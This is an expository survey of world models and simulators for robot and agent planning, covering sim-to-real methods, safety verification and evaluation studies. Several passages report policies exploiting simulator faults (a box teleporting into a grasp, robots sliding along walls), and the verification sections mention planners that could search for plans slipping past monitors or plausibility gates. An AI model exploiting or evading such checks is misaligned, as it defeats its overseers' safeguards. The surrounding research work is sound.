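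*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a policy trained inside a world model to make a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, pick up a box. The policy learned to move the robot's hand into a lifting pose, at which point the simulated box teleported into its grasp. The team ran this policy on the real robot, recorded what happened, and used the recordings to correct the world model. This collects data efficiently because the policy leads straight to the model's faults. It also means running a policy known to be wrong on real hardware, which is fine when the robot is lifting a box but would be dangerous if it were lifting a pan of hot oil.

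Exploitation can be less obvious. *WoVR* (2026) tested WMPO, an existing method for training robot policies in a world model, on two real arms. The success rate rose by 13.4 percentage points on a Franka arm but by only 3.4 on a less precise AgileX arm, and the paper suggests that hallucination in the world model may have limited the gain. With 30 trials for each of three tasks, 3.4 points is about three trials, so the AgileX policy may not have improved at all.

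More searching can make a plan worse. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) ran planners on several released world models and carried out the plan held after each round of search, not only the final one. The predicted result improved as the search went on, but in seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The paper compares such plans to adversarial examples, which are inputs adjusted until a neural network gets them wrong.

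Not every planner shows this pattern. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) tested for it in planners that follow the model's gradients, meaning that they calculate which small change to the actions would raise the score most. It compared the return predicted for each executed plan with the return the plan received. Every planner was too optimistic, but by nearly the same amount. Combining gradients with sampling was no worse than sampling alone, although one might expect planners that follow gradients to find faults faster than random sampling does.

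### Penalties and short rollouts

One remedy is to lower a plan's score wherever the model is unsure. MOPO, a method that Tianhe Yu and colleagues published in 2020, trains several models on the same recordings and replaces the predicted reward r with

r − λu

where u is an estimate of the model's uncertainty about that state and action, and λ sets how heavily it counts. If the penalty is always at least as large as the harm the model's error can do, the penalized total is a lower limit on what the policy will earn in reality.

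With a large λ, the agent stays close to what the recordings contain and rejects good plans because they are new, while a small λ lets it exploit faults again. Training several models also takes more computing time, and models that learned from the same data can all make the same mistake. In the example with 100 plans, the penalty would not change which plan is chosen, because the uncertainty is the same for every plan. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* points to a further weakness in checks for unfamiliar predictions. The planner has already optimized the predicted course of events to look like a success, so a bad plan can look as normal as a good one.

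Another remedy is to start many short simulated rollouts from states the agent has actually visited, so errors have little time to build up in the way the simulation lemma describes. Michael Janner and colleagues proposed this for training policies in 2019. A planner can do something similar by simulating a long plan, carrying out only the first few actions, and planning again from a new observation.

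Short rollouts miss late consequences. A plan that puts a can on the edge of a shelf looks fine if the simulation ends before the can falls. Planners therefore usually add an estimate of the rewards after the last simulated step, but that estimate is also learned and can also be wrong. In the study of gradient-based planners, the predicted return was too high by 2.05 to 2.19 with a horizon of ten steps and by 2.41 to 2.56 with 30, so shortening the horizon removed only a small part of the error. The paper attributes the error to the estimate of later rewards, which the team had deliberately fitted to favour the better outcomes in the data.

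Developers can also restrict what the planner may propose. In *Back on Track* (2026), the planner takes over when a robot's usual policy gets into trouble, and only has to return the robot to a state from which that policy can finish the job. It searches near recorded actions, which the paper says reduces exploitation of the model without eliminating it. *CriticJEPA* (2026) argues for using world models mainly to judge plans that come from elsewhere, with optimization making only short corrections. Restricting the search lets it find fewer faults, but also makes it miss some good plans that nobody has recorded.

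### Language models as simulated worlds

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether actions that work in a language model's imitation of an environment also work in the original. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on recorded interactions with five text environments. GPT-4o produced the recordings for four of these, including failed runs. There were 70,000 runs for the web shop and 40,000 for each of the other three.

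The team then had seven agents do the same tasks twice, once in the original environment and once inside the world model. Finally, it replayed the actions from the world model in the original environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the success rate of the agents that acted in the original environment from the start. A ratio of 1 means that the agents lost nothing on average by working in the imitation. (The "real" environments are themselves programs. WebShop, for example, is a simulated store.)

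| Environment | Exact next-state predictions (Qwen-based model) | Consistency ratio (Qwen-based) | Consistency ratio (Llama-based) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household chores | 99.9% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| SciWorld, simple science experiments | 98.6% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| TextWorld, text adventures | 70.6% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| WebShop, online shopping | 79.1% | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| StableToolBench, calls to software tools | 48.9% | not measured (single step) | not measured (single step) |

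The first three worlds have fixed rules and a limited number of objects. TextWorld's low share of exact predictions is partly an artefact, since the same room can be described in different words. In WebShop, the model has to invent search results for a catalogue it can't see. For the GPT-4o agent, the ratio with the Qwen-based model was 0.56, but it rose to nearly 1 when the team started the simulated runs from real search results. Weather forecasters similarly correct their models with new measurements, which they call data assimilation. The team reports the improvement for only this agent, but it makes sense because the model has much less to invent once the real products are on the page.

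The ratio also depends on which agent is acting. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent, scored only 0.16 in the Qwen-based WebShop, probably because it took actions that GPT-4o had rarely taken in the recordings. In SciWorld, training on runs from four agents instead of GPT-4o alone raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81, with the same amount of data.

A good average ratio can hide a lot of disagreement on individual tasks. In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the same Qwen-based model on 200 WebShop tasks. A Qwen3-8B agent solved 29 of them directly, and its replayed actions solved 24, for a ratio of 0.83. But the agent succeeded both ways on only ten tasks, and the other 14 replay successes were on tasks it had failed when acting directly. Ten out of 29 is the more relevant figure for choosing a plan for one particular purchase.

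The errors were also much worse for weak agents. In TextWorld, the smallest agent, Qwen3-0.6B, succeeded on 85 of 200 tasks in the world model, but all 85 failed on replay. GPT-5 had no false successes. A developer who tested only strong agents would overestimate the simulator's accuracy.

Huang and colleagues trace part of the problem to how developers train such models. A predicted shop page that leaves out the product the customer wants can still match the real page almost word for word. They trained the model further with a different reward. A fixed language model calculates how likely the recorded next action is after the real page and after the predicted page, and the closer the two probabilities are, the higher the reward. If the wanted product is missing, clicking on it becomes very unlikely and the reward drops. The extra training cut the smallest agent's false successes from 85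 to 19 and raised the number of preserved WebShop tasks for Qwen3-8B from 10 to 14 out of 29. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) similarly finds, for models that predict images, that gains in planning follow a decision-based measure more closely than they follow prediction error.

Even an imperfect text world can help an agent choose its actions. Huang and colleagues had agents propose five possible actions at each step, simulate the next page for each, and pick the most promising action. With the original world model, Qwen3-8B's success rate in WebShop rose from 14.5% to 24%, and GPT-4o's rose from 19% to 26%. The method required seven model calls per step.

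Li, Wang and colleagues tried the veto instead. In WebShop, a purchase ends the task and can't be undone. Before buying, the agent simulated the purchase, and it went ahead only if the world model predicted success. The team varied how many such checks an agent could make:

| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
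| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

Checking helped every agent, but more checks often helped less. The team's explanation is that repeated checks fill up the agent's context and change how it behaves, which takes the simulation away from its training data. Repeated attempts also give a wrong prediction of success more chances to get through. (Differences of a point or two may be due to chance.)

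Developers have since built much larger text worlds. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents models trained on more than ten million recorded runs in seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web browsers and Android phones. Its benchmark grades each predicted response against the real one on five criteria. Given Huang and colleagues' results, replays would also be useful, since a response can be very similar to the real one and still lead the agent to choose the wrong action.

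### Proving that a plan is safe

Rollouts only show some of the things that could happen. If a plan breaks the glass once in 10,000 runs, 1,000 rollouts will probably not reveal it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose giving AI systems a mathematical guarantee instead, and they describe three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, including what nobody knows for sure.
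- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, for example that the probability of touching the glass must stay below one in 100,000.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone can check.

The verifier only has to show that the plan meets the specification in every course of events the world model allows, or in all but a small share of them. It can do this without understanding the AI system that made the plan. The paper ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect, such as a video model, ranks near the bottom. Models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proven to be consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still.

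One objection is that the proof covers only the model. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but they had no such guarantee for the landing, or even against a faulty transistor in the computer. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Biology is even harder to model. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson also argues that nobody could measure the starting state of such a system in enough detail. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likewise argues that the approach shifts the problem to showing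 that the world model matches the real world.

Proponents accept that the guarantee is relative to a model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the model doesn't have to be exact, as long as its limits on what can happen are never wrong. For example, a model can correctly keep a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Similarly, a model of the can might allow for any friction between two values, and the verifier would have to show that the plan is safe for all of them. Allowing for ranges also reduces the need to measure the starting state precisely. Such a model, called a sound overapproximation, includes everything that can really happen and probably some things that can't.

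The proponents add a second layer of protection in case the limits are wrong. A monitor checks whether events stay within what the model allows, and if they don't, a simpler and more cautious controller takes over. The verifier then only needs to show that this backup can still restore safety over the next few steps, which is much easier than proving that a long plan is safe. The length of the plan matters for the same reason as in the simulation lemma. If the model has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues' formula guarantees only a 37% chance that a plan proven safe over 1,000 steps is safe in reality.

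A sound model would also protect against exploitation, since it contains no false opportunities for a search to find. But if its limits are so wide that it allows for almost anything, the verifier can approve very few plans. Narrowing the limits requires evidence about the real system, which brings back the problem of validation. Engineers can probably gather that evidence for a robot in a closed cell, but it is hard to see what the limits would be for a system that talks to people. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to inspect, and suggest allowing for a set of possible behaviours instead. They also argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to be dangerous, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. That doesn't quite follow, because people may be unable to read or check the AI system's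 own model.

The main attempt to put the proposal into practice, *Safeguarded AI*, has changed direction. This £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) originally aimed to show that AI could run physical systems such as power grids with quantitative safety guarantees. ARIA has dropped a planned funding call for such applications and is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects instead. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann explains that AI progressed faster than expected and that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. ARIA also moved £18 million of the programme's funding from training specialized AI systems to building verification tools. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and ARIA still hopes to reach physical systems later.

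Software is easier to start with because a program is a formal object, so a proof can apply to the code itself. Ammann cites seL4, the verified core of an operating system, which held up when attackers tested it on real machines, including a helicopter. The proof still depends on the hardware working as specified.

### Rejecting impossible predictions

A more modest safeguard is to check each prediction for physical impossibility before the robot acts on it. Barak Or (2026), in *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?*, describes a gate of this kind. Or heads STATE16, a company that works on AI for physical systems. The gate asks up to four questions about a proposed movement:

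1. Could the robot get from each predicted position to every later one in the time available?
2. Do the predicted movements change more abruptly than the motors allow?
3. Does each predicted step match the action that is supposed to cause it, according to a separate learned model?
4. If the predictor forecasts 20 steps at once, does it get the same result as when it forecasts ten steps and then ten more?

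The gate divides each violation by the permitted amount and takes the largest result. If that exceeds a threshold, the robot uses a fallback movement. The limits can come from the robot's specifications, but Or took them from recordings of PushT, a task in which a robot pushes an object across a flat surface. In the experiments, Or altered recorded movements in six ways, for example by delaying the motors' response or pairing movements with the wrong actions, and then replayed the gate's decisions.

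The gate stopped 87.7% of the invalid movements and wrongly replaced 8.5% of the valid ones. A much simpler check, which only measured how far each step was from a learned model's prediction, stopped 89.2% and wrongly replaced 4.7%. The full gate has the advantage of reporting which condition failed. Smoothness and reachable positions alone identified invalid movements only slightly better than guessing, because a movement can look natural and still not be what the commanded actions would produce.

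Passing the gate doesn't show that a plan is safe or that it will work, as Or points out. For example, a simulated can that never slips would pass. Also, the invalid movements in the test were altered recordings, whereas a planner that has to get past the gate would search for bad plans that pass it. The gate can only check what it measures. In the PushT experiments, it tracked two numbers, neither of which was the pushed object's position, so it could have missed an object that teleported, as the humanoid's box did.

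## How simulators are kept close to reality

A gate like Or's catches some of a simulator's faults as they occur. Developers can also remove faults beforehand by measuring the real system and adjusting the simulator to match. They usually start with physical constants such as friction, then correct the errors that adjusting the constants can't fix, and finally allow for what they still don't know.

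### System identification

In system identification, a team records the commands it sends to a real system and how the system moves. It then replays the commands in the simulator and adjusts the simulator's parameters until the simulated motion matches the recording as closely as possible.

Suppose a robot slides a can across a table at a starting speed v of one metre per second. If μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity, the can's position after t seconds, until it stops, is

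x = vt − ½μgt²

A camera records three positions. The team tries several values of μ and adds up the squared differences from the recording:

| Friction coefficient | After 0.1 s | After 0.2 s | After 0.3 s | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | 8.6 cm | 14.0 cm | 16.9 cm | |
| 0.2 | 9.0 cm | 16.1 cm | 21.2 cm | 22.7 |
| 0.3 | 8.5 cm | 14.1 cm | 16.8 cm | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 8.0 cm | 12.2 cm | 12.7 cm | 21.0 |

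Real robots have many parameters, so teams use a search program to find values that make the simulated robot move like the real one. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, hung four-legged robots in the air and had them swing their legs at increasing speed. They fitted the inertia, damping, friction and position-measurement offset of each joint, plus one delay for the whole robot, which makes 49 parameters for a robot with 12 joints. The search used only about 20 seconds of recorded motion, but it ran 4,096 simulated robots at once and took 10 to 24 hours on a single graphics card.

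The team then trained walking policies for a robot called ANYmal in both the fitted and unfitted simulators. The real robot walked steadily with the policy from the fitted simulator, but with the other policy it failed to walk forward and a crane had to catch it.

The main weakness of the method is that a fitted parameter also compensates for hidden errors elsewhere, so its value works only as long as those errors stay the same. If the can really started at 0.95 metres per second, the best friction coefficient would be 0.26, and the team's 0.30 would be wrong even though the simulation matches the recording. Similarly, for Tytan, another of Bjelonic and colleagues' robots, the fitted inertia of one joint was about four times the expected value, probably in part because the design files understated the inertia of the leg.

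Some parameters cannot be separated. If a joint's inertia, damping and controller strength are all multiplied by the same factor, the joint moves exactly as before, so the factor cannot be determined from recordings of its motion. The team therefore treated the controller's settings as known.

The recorded motion also has to depend on the parameter being estimated. For example, a recording of a can standing still doesn't show how it slides. Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, fitted a first set of parameters from ordinary movements. They then used the simulator to find commands that would make the motion most sensitive to the parameters, ran those commands on the real robot and fitted the parameters again. On a separate minute of driving, the first fit reduced the error in the robot's predicted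 position by 13% and the second by 33%. The first fit helped very little in a test of how well the robot could tilt its body on command, probably because the ordinary movements had involved hardly any tilting.

### Learned corrections

System identification can only set parameters that the simulator already has. If the physics engine has no formula for how a motor weakens under load, no setting will reproduce that effect. Developers can instead keep the engine and train a small neural network to correct its errors. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes two ways to do this. The network can change the policy's action before it reaches the simulated robot. It can also change the motor forces at every step of the physics calculation, which lets it correct more of the engine's errors.

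In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) recorded a Unitree G1 humanoid, replayed its actions in the simulator and trained a network to adjust each action so that the simulated robot ended up where the real one had. If the simulator overestimates the strength of the motors, for example, the network learns to weaken the leg movements, and the simulated robot stops making jumps that are beyond the real one. The team then trained the policy further in the corrected simulator and ran it on the real robot without the correction.

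To compare methods, the team first used a second simulator in place of reality. This was the average error in body position when it replayed the same actions:

| Correction | After 0.25 s | After 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 mm | 80.8 mm |
| System identification | 19.4 mm | 77.6 mm |
| Network that corrects the predicted state | 24.4 mm | 68.1 mm |
| Network that corrects the action | 19.9 mm | 37.9 mm |

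No method helped much over a quarter of a second, but differences appeared later as errors built up. The network that corrected the predicted state had overfitted to its training data, and its errors grew during the replay. On the real robot, correcting the action reduced the tracking error from 61 to 50 millimetres for a kick, and from 159 to 112 millimetres for a movement that was not in the correction's training data.

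The team estimated that it needed more than 400 recordings to correct all 23 joints. But the movements overheated the motors and two robots broke, so the team settled for 100 recordings and corrected only the four ankle joints.

In *Contact-UAN*, Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a network on only six and a half minutes of recorded walking. The network receives just the last 60 milliseconds of data from one joint at a time, so it has little opportunity to memorize particular movements. On recordings of running, which were not in its training data, it reduced the simulator's error in total motor force by 69%.

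Their work also shows how a correction can make the simulator worse. Each replay has to start from the robot's recorded position. The simulator computes the force on a foot from how far the foot sinks into the ground, so a two-millimetre error in the robot's height can halve that force. If the starting force is wrong, the network learns to compensate for that error. The team therefore trained a separate model to estimate the starting position from the robot's sensors. In a test with a second simulator as the target, policies stayed upright for 20 seconds in 97% of runs with these estimates, compared with 50% with a more direct estimate.

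### Reconstructing real scenes

A policy that uses a camera also needs the simulated scene to look right. Building a copy of a particular kitchen by hand takes a long time, so several teams now reconstruct scenes from video. In *PolaRiS* (2025), a user scans the surroundings, the robot and the objects, then combines the scans into a test scene.

*ReVeal* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) builds a simulated scene from one to three minutes of phone video. A program works out where the phone was for each frame. A method called Gaussian splatting then represents the scene as many small, soft-edged patches of colour and adjusts them until the rendered views match the frames. The program then turns the patches into solid surfaces for the simulator. The team separately reconstructs the objects that the robot will handle.

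The team compared three versions of this process on eight scenes. It held out one frame in eight and compared each held-out frame with the reconstruction seen from the same viewpoint. The team measured similarity with an image-recognition network of a kind that robot policies also use. Similarity averaged 0.50 for the weakest version and 0.70 for the best, where 1 means identical.

Plain and shiny surfaces are the hardest to reconstruct. A blank wall looks much the same from every angle, so the video gives few clues about its distance, and the reconstructed surface may have bumps or holes. This matters because robots do much of their work on tabletops. The best version reduced the problem with a neural network that estimates depth from single images.

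Across eight tasks, the simulator versions with more accurate scenes also predicted real success rates better. With three versions, the rankings for scene accuracy and prediction would match by chance one time in six, but the team found the same association when it compared individual workspaces.

A scan shows what a scene looks like but not how heavy a box is or how easily it slides. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) therefore combines a phone scan with models of soft objects fitted to how the real objects behave.

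### Domain randomization

Some simulator parameters remain uncertain, and others vary from place to place. In domain randomization, developers run the simulator with many values for these parameters instead of one best guess. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes visual randomization, which varies properties such as lighting and texture, from dynamics randomization, which varies properties such as mass and friction.

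Developers mostly vary a simulator's parameters during training, which keeps a policy from overfitting to one version of the simulator, as *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) explains. Varying them is also useful in testing. If the table's friction could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, a plan that succeeds only at 0.3 is unreliable, but a single simulated run at 0.3 would not reveal that.

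*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen and Hu, 2021) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, a policy trained this way can succeed in reality without any real training data. It also shows why memory helps. By remembering how the can slid a moment ago, a robot can work out which of the simulated tables the real one resembles. The method can't prepare a policy for something that none of the simulated versions contain, such as a wet patch in the middle of the table.

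If the ranges are too wide, the policy becomes overcautious because it is trained for conditions that never occur. Sobanbabu and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with a heavy load on its back, using either moderate or wide ranges. With the wide ranges, its errors were 1.75 times as large in forward jumps and 1.4 times as large in turning jumps, although it tilted its body more accurately. Bjelonic and colleagues stopped randomizing the robot's own parameters once they had fitted them, as did Fey and colleagues. Both groups still varied the ground friction and pushed the simulated robot, which makes sense because those conditions do change in the real world.

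Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, apply the idea to language models that use software tools. They took 199 tasks from existing benchmarks and altered them in 22 ways, each of which corresponds to a bug report or a published finding. They group the alterations under observation, action, reward and transition, like the gaps described by Liu and colleagues. The average losses across 21 models were very uneven:

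| What the team changed | Example | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A typing error in the request | Under 5 points |
| Action | A second tool with the same name | 10 to 20 points |
| Reward | A costlier tool with "Budget" in its name | About 40 points |
| Transition | The first call to a tool times out | About 30 points |

The small loss for observation reflects only typing errors and rewording, not bigger changes such as the switch from English to Chinese, which GPT-5 handled very poorly. Larger models were not reliably more robust. When tools failed, Qwen3-32B lost 38 points and the smaller Qwen3-8B lost 29.

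The team then trained a model with three billion parameters on about 4,000 altered examples. Misleading tool descriptions lowered its score by 33 points, compared with 45 points for the same model trained on clean examples. Failing tools lowered its score by 23 points instead of 32, although the training contained no failing tools. The team thinks the model had become more persistent and was less likely to give up and reply that the tool seemed to be broken.

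The team made the first call fail every time and tested no live systems, so these losses don't measure how often agents would fail in real use. The scoring also gives zero to a model that gives up after the software refuses it access, though in a real company it may be better to stop and tell the user. Apart from OpenAI's o4-mini, the team tested only open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the strongest current agents.

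### Data assimilation

The methods described so far improve a simulator before a run starts, whereas data assimilation corrects the simulated state during the run, whenever a new measurement arrives. The standard calculation is the Kalman update, which averages the forecast and the measurement, giving more weight to whichever is more certain.

Suppose a model forecasts a temperature of 20 degrees with a variance P of 4, which means a typical error of two degrees. A thermometer with a variance R of 1 shows 23 degrees. The weight of the measurement is

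K = P / (P + R) = 4 / 5 = 0.8

The new estimate is the forecast plus K times the difference, or 20 + 0.8 × 3 = 22.4 degrees. Its variance is (1 − K)P = 0.8, lower than that of either the forecast or the thermometer.

The model then forecasts the next temperature from 22.4 degrees. If this step adds 3.2 to the variance, the variance is back to 4 when the next measurement arrives, so the error doesn't grow as the cycle repeats. Without measurements, the variance would reach 32.8 after ten steps, a typical error of almost six degrees.

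Weather services make this kind of correction every day, with millions of variables. They also estimate how errors in different places are correlated, so they can use a pressure reading from one ship to correct the simulated wind some distance away.

A digital twin applies the same principle to one particular object, such as a jet engine or a robot. It's a simulation that keeps receiving measurements from its real counterpart. It can update parameters as well as the current state, which is useful because a robot's joints change as they warm up and wear out. Bjelonic and colleagues suggest this kind of continuous adjustment as an extension of their method. (Some robotics papers also call a model a digital twin if it was only fitted once.)

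Data assimilation can only track what has already happened. When a developer simulates what would happen if a robot poured from the kettle, there are no measurements of the pour to correct the simulation with. The twin provides a better starting point, but the simulator's errors build up from there as usual.

Constant corrections can hide a bad simulator. Suppose the temperature model wrongly loses three degrees at every step. With a measurement at every step, the corrected estimate settles only 0.75 degrees too low, which looks fairly good. Over ten steps without measurements, the same model ends up about 30 degrees too low. To find out whether a twin can predict anything, its developers have to compare its forecasts with the measurements before applying corrections, and over periods as long as the plans they want to test.

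### Predict, test, refit and test again

Military analysts call the combination of simulations and field tests "model-test-model". The team first simulates the planned test and records the prediction. It then runs the real test, enters the actual conditions into the simulator, and refits the simulator to the results. Finally, it checks the refitted simulator against tests not used for fitting.

Without the last step, a good match proves little. In the can example, a curve of the form x = at + bt² + ct³ has three adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through the three recorded positions, with an error of zero compared with 0.04 for the friction formula. But the curve predicts that after one second the can is at 26 centimetres and speeding up, while the friction formula, with a coefficient of 0.30, predicts that it has stopped at about 17 centimetres. Only a later measurement would show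 which model is right.

A check proves more when the new data differ more from the data used to build the simulator. Wang and colleagues held back frames from the same video they used for the reconstruction, so those frames can reveal a badly reconstructed table but not what happens when somebody moves the lamp. Bjelonic and colleagues went further by changing the controller's settings and, on one robot, using random joint movements. Fey and colleagues set a harder test still by fitting their correction to walking and checking it on running.

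If a team adjusts a simulator after a poor validation result and then checks it against the same tests, those tests have become part of the fitting data. Each further round of validation therefore needs new real trials.

### When less detail works better

More realistic physics doesn't always produce better robots. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained policies to guide four-legged robots through unfamiliar buildings. Once a second, the policy took in a depth image and output a speed and direction. In the detailed simulation, a controller converted this command into forces on the leg joints, and the physics engine calculated the motion 240 times a second. In the simple simulation, the robot had no moving legs, and the program moved it directly to where the command would take it unless something was in the way.

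The team then tested the policies on a real Spot robot in an office lobby, with 15 runs for each type of training:

| Training | Success in simulation | Success in reality | Near-collisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, in the simulator Habitat | 60% | 40% | 41.2 |
| Detailed, in the simulator iGibson | 20% | about 67% | 12.9 |
| Simple, in Habitat | 93% | 100% | 3.1 |

Truong and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that the simple simulation runs faster. In a comparison on another robot, it gave the policy about ten times as much experience in less than half the training time. The second is that the policies trained with detailed physics had adapted to the errors in that physics. When the team moved one of them from Habitat to iGibson, its success rate fell from 50% to 22%, even though both simulators use the same physics engine. Spot's manufacturer also keeps the robot's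 leg controller secret, so the detailed simulation modeled a different one.

Real data still made Spot's paths more efficient, with a score of 89% instead of 83%. The team measured how far the robot's actual speed differed from the commanded speed in 6,000 trials and added errors of that size to the simple simulation. This is also system identification, but of the robot's overall motion instead of its joints.

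The result from Truong and colleagues concerns training, and a simulation that doesn't model a robot's legs can't test whether the robot will slip. The result also depends on the robot already walking well. They limit their conclusion to tasks that a policy can control through high-level commands, and they consider detailed simulation essential for learning to walk or to handle objects with dexterity.

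Later work on legged robots supports that limit. ANYmal failed to walk with the policy trained in the unfitted simulator. Fey and colleagues argue that the accuracy a simulator needs depends on the task. They trained two policies to make a humanoid robot jump as high as possible, one with their motor correction and one without. On the real robot, the policy trained without the correction failed during landing. The other jumped higher than before and landed stably, even when someone pushed the robot.

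## Robot trials: does simulation rank policies as reality does?

A simulator can reproduce recorded motions closely and still score policies wrongly, so researchers also compare its scores with those from the real robot. They run each of several policies on a set of tasks, from every starting scene, both in simulation and on the robot. Because the paired runs start from the same scene, any difference between the scores comes from the simulator or from chance.

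### Robots that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, used this design to test whether the results of a navigation contest held entirely in simulation would carry over to a real robot. They trained nine navigation policies in Habitat, the contest's simulator. Some used a colour camera, some a depth camera, and some estimated depth from colour pictures.

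A small wheeled robot called LoCoBot then had to drive between five points in a room with cardboard boxes as obstacles. The team arranged the boxes in three ways, scanned each layout with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into Habitat. Each of the nine policies drove five routes three times in every layout, for a total of 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones. The real runs took 40.5 hours, while a round of simulated runs took less than a minute.

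With the contest's settings, nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, but real success rates varied widely, and the correlation between the two was only 0.18. The main cause was the way Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, and the policies learned to use this as a shortcut. The real robot stops when it touches something.

The team then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. Turning sliding off and leaving out the random error gave the best match. In the table, "efficiency" is a score from 0 to 1 that rewards reaching the goal by a short route, and the last row is calculated from the team's averages for each policy:

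| | Contest settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Correlation for efficiency | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order for efficiency, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |
| Average simulated efficiency minus real efficiency | +0.10 | −0.05 |

The improved correlations are probably somewhat too high, because the team chose the settings using real results from the same nine policies. A fair test would need new policies. Still, much of the improvement came from removing a fault with a clear physical explanation, so the improvement is unlikely to be just a lucky fit. It is harder to explain why the chosen settings include no random error in the robot's movement, since real robots never move exactly as commanded. The team suspects that its model of these errors did not suit the robot.

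### Matching the arm and the picture

With SIMPLER, Li and colleagues applied the paired design to robot arms, running over 1,500 paired evaluations on two types of robot. Kadian and colleagues' boxes stayed in place, but a robot arm moves the objects around it, and a slightly different grasp can change everything that follows. The policies were trained on recordings of real robots, so a policy could fail in simulation just because the table looked different from those in the recordings.

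To match the arm's movements, the team used system identification, fitting the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints to recordings from existing datasets. When the simulated gripper replayed the commands of a recorded grasp, it missed the Coke can with the real controllers' values but picked it up with the fitted ones. The fit also improved the ranking of policies, with a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.031, compared with 0.070 and 0.100 for two less accurate settings.

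To match the pictures, the team removed the robot and the objects from a photograph of the real scene and pasted the result behind the simulated ones, much as film-makers use a green screen. They also copied textures from photographs onto the simulated objects and recoloured the arm. They tested these steps separately with three policies that opened and closed drawers:

| What the team matched to the real scene | Average gap between simulated and real success rates |
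|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.27 |
| Background | 0.20 |
| Drawer and arm | 0.33 |
| Background and drawer | 0.25 |
| Background, drawer and arm | 0.14 |

Matching only the drawer and the arm left a larger gap between simulation and reality than matching nothing. The team suspects that inconsistencies between parts of a picture disrupt the policies. If so, improving a simulator one part at a time may widen the gap at first.

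Across three tasks and six policies, the fully matched version of SIMPLER had an average correlation of 0.92 with the real results and an MMRV of 0.056. The version that averages over many varied scenes did worse, at 0.78 and 0.143. Developers often skip the simulator and measure how closely a policy's actions match those in recordings it has not seen. This was a poor guide to real performance, with a correlation of 0.31 and an MMRV of 0.375.

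The team also used the simulator to predict how changing the robot arm's appearance would affect two policies, Octo-Base and RT-1-X. In simulation, Octo-Base never picked up the can when the arm had its original colours, but succeeded in 29% of trials with one of the adjusted versions. RT-1-X was much less sensitive to the arm's appearance. The team then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, which also hurt Octo-Base's performance more than RT-1-X's. This is good evidence for the simulator because the team had not adjusted it to fit the gift-paper trials.

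### Policies in generated video

SIMPLER needs a 3D model of every object, including a cabinet with moving drawers that had to be built by hand, whereas a video model needs only a starting picture. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* uses a video model to test policies that control ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot. A policy proposes one second of movement at a time, as 50 actions, and the video model generates the frames that should follow from the planned arm positions. It generates all four camera views as tiles of one picture, which helps keep them consistent.

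The team compared eight versions of the Gemini Robotics On-Device policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. The tests used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, including instructions with typing errors or in another language. People watched the videos and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, and its success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low.

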